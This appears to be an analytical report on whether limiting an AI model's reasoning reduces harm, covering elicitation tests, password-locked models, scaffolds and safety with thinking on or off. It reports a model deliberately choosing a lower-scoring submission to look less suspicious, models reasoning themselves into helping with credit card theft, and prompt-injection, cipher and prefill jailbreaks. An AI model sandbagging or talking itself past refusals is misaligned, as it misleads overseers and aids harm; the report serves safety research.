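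Screening customers' fine-tuning data would be difficult. A filter can look for malware or instructions for making a toxin, but the examples that restored reasoning in Sheikh's experiment were harmless chat responses. Many customers would submit similar data for legitimate purposes, such as teaching a support assistant to work through a billing dispute, and could undo the limiter by accident. Testing the fine-tuned model for multistep reasoning would catch more of these cases than inspecting the data. The developer would then have to withhold models from customers who had done nothing wrong, or offer fine-tuning only to those it trusts with the full model.

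## Measuring what a limited model can still do

After a developer limits a model's reasoning, a low score on multistep problems is weak evidence that the model can't solve them. The model may recognise a right answer that it fails to write from scratch. If the developer has only switched off thinking mode, the model may still reason in its ordinary answer, or without writing the reasoning down. Someone may also build a scaffold that guides a weak model through a long task, or restore the ability by fine-tuning. The developer needs to test for each of these possibilities separately.

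### Reasoning that moves into the answer

A model with thinking mode off can still write out its reasoning steps in the answer. In steering experiments by Sheng and colleagues, raising the score of the token that ends thinking made one model's answers much longer, but their steering vector did not. The amount of reasoning that moves into the answer therefore seems to depend on how the developer cuts the thinking short.

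Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview says that the model occasionally writes text resembling its extended thinking in its replies to the user. Anthropic gives no rate and does not link this to thinking mode being off, so the observation shows only that the model does not always keep its thinking separate from its answers.

The effort researchers put into stopping models from reasoning is also informative. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a study of maths without a chain of thought, Greenblatt told models to reply with a number and no reasoning, and gave ten examples of how to do so. Where possible, Greenblatt also started the response with "Answer:" so that the number had to come next.

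Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that disables reasoning. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a companion study, needed 20 examples and a prewritten opening to get the model to answer without reasoning, and it counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Some prompts set off reasoning so often that Greenblatt left the Gemini models out of one comparison. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text.

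A tester can measure how much reasoning leaks into the answer by running the same problems twice with thinking mode off. In one run the model answers freely, and in the other it has to begin with the final answer. If it solves 70% of the problems in the first run and 45% in the second, the 25-point difference probably comes from working it wrote out in the answer. A developer who reports only the second figure would understate what the deployed model can do, because customers use a model that can write whole paragraphs before it gives a final answer.

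### Silent reasoning about facts

The second run measures what the model can work out without writing out its reasoning. Researchers often test this with multi-hop questions, where each part depends on the answer to the previous one. One of Greenblatt's examples is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

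As with the Colosseum question, a right answer may come from memory. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by using invented facts. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned these facts through fine-tuning but could not combine two of them without writing out their reasoning. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, so the failure with two invented facts is weak evidence about facts learned in pretraining.

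Greenblatt combined real facts that were unlikely to appear together, and designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The table shows the share of questions that three models answered correctly without writing any reasoning.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

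On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include the benefit of filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300, added after the question). Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three.

Much of the difficulty is recalling the facts. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 lookup tables for each hop and repeated the question and the tables, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Agents often have the relevant facts in the prompt too, because their tools put them there. A test that relies on recall could underestimate how many steps a limited agent can take without writing out its reasoning.

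Adding one dependent step can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Opus 4.5 gave the sum of two recalled numbers correctly 85.7% of the time, but when the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals that sum, it was right only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%.

### Silent reasoning in mathematics

Greenblatt's maths test contains 907 fairly easy competition problems. In one, the model has to count the ways police could handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Opus 4.5 gave the right answer, 105, without writing any working, though the prompt repeated the problem five times.

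| Model | Problem given once | Problem given five times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% |

Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. When its written reasoning was blocked, it could still solve more than half as many. Repetition probably helps in the same way as filler tokens, by adding parallel computation.

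These scores would mean little if the model had memorised the problems. On several well-known competition sets, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without reasoning, and it did no worse on the harder problems than on the easier ones. Greenblatt took this as a sign of memorisation and collected more obscure problems. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 likewise attributes the model's high score without reasoning on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high school students, to leaked answers. A limited model could keep such a score without being able to reason, so testers need problems that the model has not seen.

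The same ability can be measured as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On Greenblatt's problems, Anthropic puts the silent time horizon of both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at about 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeats the problem. The human times are approximate because Opus 4.5 estimated how long a strong high school competitor would need.

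Anthropic reports that the later Mythos Preview has a much longer time horizon with a chain of thought than without one, but does not publish the figures. It expects the model to be significantly worse at covert tasks that need sequential reasoning. It acknowledges that it has not broadly tested which harmful tasks the model can do without extended thinking, and that some, such as subtle sandbagging, may need little of it.

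A horizon of a few minutes would severely limit a model that produced only one answer. But an agent gets a new allowance each time it writes a command and reads the result, so the total task can be much longer. Ability without written reasoning also grew considerably between the oldest and newest models in these tests, so a developer can't assume that a limit measured on one model will hold for its successor.

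### Two planning abilities and one low score

A further problem with planning tests is that a single score can combine abilities that respond differently to a limiter. Huang and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight planning tasks, each with 130 questions. The questions are about formal puzzles in which every action has stated conditions and effects. In some tasks, the model must determine which actions are possible now, what an action would change, or where a proposed plan first goes wrong. In others, it must determine whether a fact could ever become true, whether an action could ever become possible, or what every successful plan must pass through.

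The models faced the questions under three conditions:

1. In the direct condition, thinking mode was off and the examples in the prompt showed only final answers.
2. In the chain-of-thought condition, thinking mode was on and the examples included worked reasoning.
3. In the scratchpad condition, the model worked as an agent that could read and write files, and kept lists of the situations it had explored and the dead ends it had found.

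The direct condition discouraged reasoning in the answer but did not prevent it. Its system prompt, the same one used in the second condition, still described how to mark off a reasoning trace.

Huang and colleagues then fitted statistical models from educational testing to the results. The best simple explanation gave each AI model two abilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and each question two difficulties, $b_1$ and $b_2$:

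$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\;\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance of meeting the first demand and a 10% chance of meeting the second will answer correctly less than 10% of the time.

The researchers call the ability to judge individual actions "operational reasoning" and the ability to judge what is reachable "structural enumeration." The table shows how each condition changed the estimated abilities relative to the direct condition.

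| Condition | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad | +1.97 | −1.19 |

An increase of 1.81 in log-odds multiplies the odds of meeting a question's operational demand by about six. Larger models were also much better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration. These estimates pool different models and are not strictly causal, but they suggest that switching off thinking mode would weaken a model's ability to predict the effects of its next action and leave its poor overview of the whole problem about the same. A developer might therefore overstate the effect on planning by testing only plan checking, or see almost no effect by testing only reachability.

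The answer format mattered even more. Huang and colleagues compared answers that the models wrote themselves with answers that they chose from four options:

| Task | Written answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first error in a plan | 45.5% | 49.2% |
| Give the effects of an action | 46.0% | 83.4% |
| Find a fact that can never become true | 29.1% | 72.1% |
| Name something every plan must pass through | 24.5% | 76.9% |
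| List all actions possible now | 15.5% | 78.8% |
| Find an action that can never become possible | 2.9% | 65.6% |

Guessing would account for about 25 percentage points of the multiple-choice score, far less than most of these gaps. A model that scores 2.9% when it has to write an answer often recognises the right answer in a list. An attacker can exploit this with a program that lists the possible moves and prompts the model to choose one.

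The models' activations also contained information that the models did not use in their answers. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements. When the answer concerned the effects of an action, the probe was right and the model wrong in 45% of cases. These results are a reason to try harder to elicit an ability before concluding that it is absent. They do not prove that the models have a hidden ability, because a probe can learn to use information that the model cannot.

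### What a scaffold adds

Storage alone helped little in these experiments. For seven of the eight models with a working agent setup, the scratchpad gave no better overall accuracy than a chain of thought. Supplying correct intermediate results helped more. On questions about which facts can become true, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% with a chain of thought and 70.0% when the prompt included a complete, verified list of what was reachable. It scored only 35.4% when it had to write a program to produce the list, mostly because it made mistakes translating the puzzle into code. Whenever its program produced a correct list, the final answer was correct.

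A scaffold can replace part of a missing ability if something outside the model does that part reliably. Ordinary planning software can do the planning for formal puzzles. To use it for an attack on a company network, somebody would first have to describe the network accurately, which may be the hardest part.

Splitting a task into smaller questions can also help. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) derives a limit on how much information a model can carry through a single response of finite length. Its experiments showed the predicted "accuracy cliff", a sharp drop in performance as a question demands more of the model. InfoQA, a system that makes a separate call for each dependent part of the question, consistently did better than single responses.

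### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small differences in reliability have large effects over many steps. If a model completes each step with probability $p$ and one failure ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. If a scaffold allows up to $k$ independent tries at each step and has a perfect checker that recognises success, the probability becomes

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^k\right)^n$$

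With $p = 0.9$ and three tries, a step fails only if all three tries fail, which happens once in a thousand times.

| Success per try | Tries per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 90.4% | 72.5% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 3 | 99.0% | 96.8% | 95.1% |

In the first two rows, a limiter that reduces reliability from 99% to 90% per step makes success at a 50-step task more than 100 times less likely, though the change would hardly show in a short conversation. In the last row, a simple scaffold reverses that entire loss.

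Weakening the model further means the attacker needs more tries, but it doesn't change the outcome. The next table shows how many tries per step would bring the success rate on a 50-step task back to about 95%, and roughly how many model calls that would take if the scaffold moves on after each success.

| Success per try | Tries allowed per step | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 56 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |
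| 10% | 66 | 500 |
| 0% | No number is enough | – |

Someone who can make 56 calls can usually make 500. A limiter that only makes reasoning less reliable therefore gives little protection against a patient attacker with a good checker, even if it cuts success per step from 90% to 10%.

This calculation assumes that somebody has already divided the task into steps, that all steps are equally hard, that a failed try does no harm, and that the checker is perfect. Real tasks can break each of these assumptions. On a network, a dozen failed logins may alert the defenders. Some steps in a cyberattack can be checked almost perfectly, because a password either works or it doesn't, but an agent that chose the wrong machine to search may not find out for hours. If the checker accepts one in ten wrong steps, a model that gets three tries at each step and succeeds on 90% of tries will finish a 50-step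 task only about 55% of the time.

The assumption most relevant to a limiter is that tries are independent. Suppose a model averages 90% because it always completes 45 of the 50 steps and never completes the other five. More tries will not help it complete those five. A limiter that makes a few essential kinds of step impossible is much stronger than one that makes every step slightly unreliable, although both might produce the same average score. Testers can tell them apart by repeating each failed step many times and checking the results step by step.

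Prompting a model to keep trying helps it much less than adding a checker at every step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which the model tries to exploit software flaws and earns up to 16 flags for its progress. It averaged 9.62 flags in a single uninterrupted attempt and 10.14 when the test software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early. A tester who tried only these prompts could miss most of what a scaffold can do.

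### Password-locked models

If every elicitation method fails on a limited model, either the ability is gone or the methods are poor. Password-locked models help distinguish these explanations. Researchers train such a model to perform well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. Because they know the ability is still there, they can measure how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password.

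*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) calls a model's accuracy with the password the "topline" and defines the "gap" as the topline minus its accuracy without the password. If a model scores 60% with the password and 10% without it, a method that raises the second score to 45% has closed 70% of the gap. This measure works only if the password restores the model's original ability. The password did so almost perfectly in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), where the locked model withholds software flaws it has found.

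The latest results show how much the choice of method matters. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares methods on two Mistral models, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy without the password, and its last two columns are for versions whose ability the researchers suppressed by circuit breaking, which trains a model's internal activations away from their usual patterns.

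| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning a low-rank adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
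| Editing attention-head networks | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the locked models, two simple prompting methods did better than fine-tuning, which testers often treat as the strongest method. Fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points over five runs for the adapter on the locked base model. On the circuit-broken base model, giving the model five examples recovered less than half as much as writing the start of its answer. A tester who used only one of these methods could have reached the wrong conclusion about at least one of the models.

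Eliciting hidden capabilities from a password-locked model does not guarantee success with other models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Its evidence comes from ten models and one team of testers. Anthropic describes a transcript showing underperformance that nobody trained into the model, in which Mythos Preview had several unfairly good submissions to choose from on a research test and deliberately picked a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious.

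A developer testing a reasoning limiter has one advantage over these researchers because it still has the original model. It can use the original's score as the topline and the original's activations to guide elicitation. *Reference-Grafting* needed only about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged runs to learn how to alter a locked model's activations. The locks in these experiments cover exam questions, short programs and software flaws, so a developer would have to build a model with a lock on multistep reasoning.

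### A test protocol

These findings suggest a test that a developer could run before release:

1. Write new tasks with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 dependent steps, and keep the lengths at which the original model usually succeeds. Some tasks can be puzzles such as tracking the order of five items, where the number of steps is exact. Others should resemble the harm in question. CyScenarioBench, a private test that Anthropic uses, has a suitable structure, with single tasks, multistep paths and full campaigns that require recovery from errors. Opus 5 solved only 33.7% of a nine-challenge selection, so a limited model's failure there would need careful comparison with the original.
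2. Test operational reasoning and structural enumeration separately, with both written and multiple-choice answers.
3. Add fluency controls. Human raters should compare the limited and original models on summaries, translations and letters, including documents that require an inference or two, because perplexity can miss lost reasoning. A prompt with 32 unrelated one-step questions is a useful match for a 32-step task. If the model fails both, it may have trouble with long prompts instead of dependent steps.
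4. Try several elicitation methods. They should include step-by-step instructions, a prewritten opening, worked examples, repeated problems and fine-tuning on a few hundred solutions, with several runs of each. Try every method first on a password-locked copy of the original model, and replace any that closes only a small part of the gap.
5. Repeat the long tasks with a scaffold that splits them up, stores results, checks each step where possible and allows at least ten tries. Give it planning software and record the number of calls.
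6. Set the pass mark before testing begins, and apply it to the best result from any condition that an attacker could reproduce. For an open-weight model, that includes fine-tuning.

One possible standard is that the limited model must solve fewer than 1% of tasks with 16 or more steps and score within five percentage points of the original model on the fluency controls. Zero successes in 300 independent tasks of this length would support the first requirement with 95% confidence, because a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time.

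Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at the whole task has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt. Demonstrating this with the same confidence would take about 30,000 tasks without a success. For the most serious harms, a developer would therefore also need to limit the number of attempts, which is possible only for a hosted model.

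## Usefulness and harmful behaviour with reasoning on and off

A reasoning limiter must also leave a model that is useful enough to deploy and less harmful than the full one. Nobody has built a convincing limited model on which to test either requirement. The closest substitute is an ordinary model run with and without its written reasoning.

### How the comparisons work

In the cleanest design, researchers give the same prompts to the same weights twice and change only the reasoning setting. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), for instance, tests 25 model configurations on 2,415 prompts in both modes, with the other available settings fixed. If a model has no switch, researchers can use a method called Zero-Thinking, in which they insert the end-of-thinking token right after the user's prompt so the model has to start its answer immediately.

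Asking a model to think less is not a reliable alternative to disabling its reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 thought for roughly 8,000 tokens per competition maths problem, whether the prompt allowed it 1,000 tokens or 32,000.

Other studies compare a reasoning model with a similar model that never had reasoning training. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the two models may also differ in their safety training and in many other ways.

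Even in the cleanest design, turning thinking off only approximates a limited model. The model still reasons silently and can write steps in its answer, as *HyperThink* (2026) and *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) both point out, so it may be more capable than a properly limited model. It may also be a worse product than a model built to answer directly, because it was trained to think first.

### Knowledge, instructions and mathematics

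That last problem can be large. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) compares chat models, versions of them trained to reason at length, and those same versions under Zero-Thinking. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, whose reasoning version was trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. MMLU-Pro is a hard general-knowledge exam, Live-Bench covers data analysis and language tasks, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as ending with a required phrase, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

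| Version | MMLU-Pro | Live-Bench | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 70.5% | 60.3% | 89.8% | 8.11 |
| Reasoning version, thinking | 71.6% | 54.1% | 76.9% | 8.03 |
| Reasoning version, Zero-Thinking | 41.2% | 38.9% | 63.2% | 7.33 |

Zero-Thinking lowered the reasoning version's MMLU-Pro score by 30 points. The original chat model, which also has no separate thinking stage, scored 70.5%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from forcing a model to work in a way it was not trained to, and much less from the absence of thinking. A developer who wants a product without long reasoning might do better to deploy the earlier chat model, though that model is still quite capable because it can work through a problem in its answer.

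Training for long reasoning had already weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the user specified the exact words that should end the response. The model planned the content correctly in its chain of thought but then added a stray "the" to the last sentence. Other models declined more. s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on a small set of worked solutions, scored 37.3% on IFEval and 43.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 77.3% and 67.1% for the original.

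The study left out mathematics and coding, where reasoning training helps most, so these losses don't mean that such training makes models worse overall. The before-and-after comparison also covers only models that learned by imitating chains of thought. It excludes QwQ-32B, which learned through large-scale reinforcement learning, because there was no chat version to compare. Under Zero-Thinking, QwQ-32B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 72.9% to 48.2% and its IFEval score from 75.6% to 64.5%, but its conversation score barely changed (8.51 to 8.57).

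Some of the models also reasoned for too long. When the researchers replaced s1.1-32B's chain of thought with a summary written by GPT-4o, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 43.8% to 69.6%. GPT-4o's own ability may explain part of the gain, but the result fits the steering experiments, in which slightly shortening the chain of thought removed mostly redundant text.

Mathematics depends more on written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half as many of Greenblatt's competition problems when it had to answer immediately. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller loss for five models that reason about images. Zero-Thinking lowered their average accuracy on visual maths problems from 63.5% to 54.4%. The closest evidence on programming is the steering experiment on program output, in which a model that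 thought much less still got about half of the answers right.

### Tasks that hardly need it

On some tasks, thinking makes almost no difference. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) used three open models to predict how individuals would answer survey questions. Switching thinking on changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, although the predictions correlated somewhat better with the real answers. Thinking also made the models 3 to 21 times slower.

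*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on single characters, such as deciding whether a string is a palindrome. Gemma 4 31B did equally well with reasoning on and off on the four tasks it had nearly mastered. Qwen3.6-27B did worse on palindromes with reasoning on, perhaps because its chain of thought disrupted the format of an answer it could already produce.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two classification tasks, detecting unsafe text and detecting hallucinations (statements that a model made up). Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but when the researchers allowed only a very low rate of false alarms, the models caught more of the real cases with reasoning off.

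Operators usually work at such low false-alarm rates because harmful messages are rare. Suppose a service checks a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises 9,990 false alarms, about ten times the number of harmful messages. At 0.01%, it raises about 100. To reach that lower rate, the operator acts only on the cases in which the filter is most confident, so the confidence scores have to separate sure cases from doubtful ones. A model that reasons before giving a verdict may be almost as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, which would explain the result. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the two modes kept the strengths of both.

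### Agents

Agents lose much more when reasoning is turned off or down. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed teams of three agents in a survival game where they had to explore, make tools, trade and fight. Some tasks required two or three agents to act at the same moment or hand work over within a few turns. The researchers took away one aid at a time. To remove reasoning, they switched it off in Gemma 4 31B and used the lowest setting Google offers for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows rewards on the hardest level as a percentage of the maximum.

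| Condition | Gemini, coordination | Gemini, other tasks | Gemma, coordination | Gemma, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set-up | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Reasoning reduced or off | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| No scratchpad | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| No messages between agents | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Cutting reasoning was the only change that lowered all four scores, but the agents still kept 55% to 75% of their performance. Customers would probably reject an agent that had lost 25% to 45% of its ability, and a safety team would still worry about the ability that remained. Cutting off messages damaged teamwork more than cutting reasoning did and left performance on the other tasks mostly intact, so a developer worried about groups of agents acting together might get more protection from restricting their communication.

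With less reasoning, Gemini's scratchpad notes shrank from an average of 207 characters to 69, and its turn-by-turn plans almost disappeared, while Gemma's notes grew from 153 characters to 228. The share of Gemma's notes containing words such as "next" or "will" doubled to 74%. Gemma seems to have moved some of its planning into the scratchpad, but its scores still fell. Testers who switch off an agent's thinking should therefore check its notes file too.

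### Which products would survive

Message sorting, moderation filters and simple data labelling would probably still work with reasoning off, and they would be cheaper and faster to run. Casual conversation might also still work, judging by QwQ-32B's MT-Bench score. A general office assistant is less certain. The original Llama chat model followed instructions very well without a thinking stage, but it could still reason in its answers. None of these studies measured translation or summarising, the tasks the proposal is most meant to preserve, so it is still an assumption that those would work.

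Disabling reasoning would most reduce the usefulness of products that people buy for hard work whose steps depend on one another, such as coding agents, research assistants and advanced maths tutors. Much of the competition between AI companies is now over such products, so a developer would have strong commercial reasons to keep the full model available for them.

### Evidence that less reasoning is safer

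Zero-Thinking raised the refusal rate for harmful requests in all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The table shows refusal rates on StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful prompts.

| Reasoning model | Its original chat model | Thinking | Zero-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2% | 37.3% | 79.8% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0% | 46.0% | 88.5% |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
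| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 95.0% | 98.3% |

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. R1-Distill-Llama-70B's refusal rate on jailbreaks rose from 28.3% to 89.1%, and QwQ-32B's rose from 10.7% to 59.7%. The other three models still refused fewer than 15% of them.

A model may refuse more harmful requests because it refuses more requests in general, and the study did not check whether the models also refused more harmless ones. *ThinkSafe* (2026) shows that training a model to refuse without deliberating can have this effect. One such method made a small Qwen model refuse 83.6% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

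Comparisons that use a built-in switch find smaller effects. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3. Turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and from 31.7% to 40.8% in the next size up. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rise from 18.3% to 20.0% was not statistically significant. Model size affected the share of unsafe answers far more than thinking did. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested ten models with a switch and found that they were also generally less safe with thinking on when given harmful requests without a jailbreak.

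DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and V3 is its counterpart without reasoning training. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, R1 gave harmful answers to 30.0% of 200 harmful requests and V3 to 18.0%. Half of the gap came from requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where the rates were 46.4% and 3.6%. These rates match 13 and 1 of 28 requests, so the number of cases is small. The researchers also note that R1 had not had extensive safety training, which could explain the difference even if reasoning itself contributed nothing.

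### How models reason themselves out of refusing

Yong and Bach (2026) describe a more direct mechanism in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They asked one model, s1.1-7B, to outline a strategy for stealing customers' credit card details from a shop. Its chain of thought identified this as a serious crime, then suggested, with no basis in the prompt, that the user might be a security professional testing defences. The model then described how to recruit an insider to install card skimmers.

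Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models whose extra training had covered only subjects such as maths, science and code. The models complied with fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT prompts before this training and 60% to 95% after it. Between 20% and 60% of the reasoning models' compliant responses contained at least one sentence justifying compliance despite the model's own objection. In more than 85% of those responses, the model had correctly recognised the request as harmful. The three models asked to label the prompts as safe or unsafe were right 95% to 99% of the time.

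The models could therefore still recognise harmful requests but were less likely to refuse them. Part of this change was present before they generated any reasoning. Yong and Bach projected s1.1-7B's activations at the last token of the prompt onto a direction associated with compliance. The reasoning model's activations already pointed strongly towards compliance, whereas the original model's pointed towards refusal. Cutting off the chain of thought can't undo that change. This fits the result for s1.1-32B, a larger model from the same series, which recovered only about a third of its lost refusals under Zero-Thinking.

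The chain of thought still affects the answer in many cases. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested this by having four models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then sampling five answers from every chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains. The variation would have been the same if the outcome had been fixed before the reasoning began.

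The opening sentence of the reasoning sometimes determined whether a model complied. Given a request about identity theft, one distilled model almost always complied if its reasoning began by adopting the task ("I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft"), but always refused if it began by describing what the user was doing ("someone is asking me how to commit identity theft").

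### Evidence that reasoning makes models safer

If a model can talk itself into complying, training should also be able to teach it to talk itself into refusing. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that does this:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show it safety rules along with relevant prompts, and collect chains of thought that apply the rules.
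3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the results, so that it learns both the rules and how to reason about them.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the rules scores the answers.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user encodes a request about untraceable payments with a letter-substitution cipher and tells o1 not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, identifies the trick and cites the rule against helping with wrongdoing. It then declines. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time while refusing fewer harmless requests. This compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

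Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying only how much the models reasoned. In one test, the model had to answer a question by reading a web page into which an attacker had inserted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". More reasoning lowered the attacker's success rate, which fell towards zero in many of the tests with clear rules. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models, including Qwen3, can benefit in the same way.

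The web-page result matters for a limiter because agents constantly read text from strangers. A limited agent might be less able to plan its own attack but easier for someone else to hijack.

Reasoning can also protect against an attacker who writes the start of the model's answer, because the model has a chance to reconsider before it continues the attacker's text. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* reports that thinking consistently helped against such attacks. On one set of harmful prompts, the attack never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B with slow thinking, but succeeded 35.2% of the time with fast thinking.

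Reasoning does not reliably help a model notice mistakes. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B sources that contained statistically impossible numbers. The models relied on these sources about as much as on sources with valid numbers, whether reasoning was on or off.

### Why the results conflict

Differences in models' safety training explain most of the conflict. According to Zaremba and colleagues, responding safely under attack requires that clear rules exist and that the model knows them, distinguishes instructions from data, and applies the rules to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments suggest that more reasoning helps with the last requirement. A model trained to reason only about mathematics may not have learned to consult any rules, in which case extra reasoning gives it more opportunity to justify a harmful response.

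Experiments that change the safety training support this explanation. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to s1.1-7B's training data, and the resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests while keeping its reasoning performance. *ThinkSafe* trained Qwen3-8B on safety reasoning that the model had generated itself. This cut the combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals from 19.6% to 4.5%, with little loss of reasoning performance. More generally, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust.

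More reasoning did not reliably protect OpenAI's models when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers often worded requests so that answering was not clearly a violation. For example, a request for advice about plagiarism can be hard to distinguish from a request for general information.

There is also evidence that thinking often has little influence on refusals in either direction. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a simple trained predictor can usually determine from a model's activations whether it will refuse, before it has written any visible reasoning. Thinking after the first few words of the chain rarely changed the outcome. This is compatible with the identity theft example, because Yamaguchi and colleagues chose that prompt from cases where different chains had led to different outcomes. On most prompts the decision may come early, and the opening words of the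 chain may determine the outcome in close cases. In GPT-OSS-20B, which had deliberative alignment training, the decision formed more gradually.

Switching off thinking may therefore quickly improve the safety of a poorly aligned model, but it is rarely the best remedy. Across five image models, Ghosal and colleagues found that Zero-Thinking cut the average success rate of jailbreaks only from 44.0% to 31.1%. Their own method leaves reasoning on and checks each step with a safety classifier. When a step looks unsafe, the method inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model rewrite the step. This cut the success rate to 5.3% and left maths accuracy unchanged. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

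### Willingness and ability

Nearly all of these safety tests measure how willing a model is to help with harm, but a limiter is meant to reduce what a willing model can do. Willingness and capability can move in opposite directions, so a change in the refusal rate doesn't show whether a limiter works.

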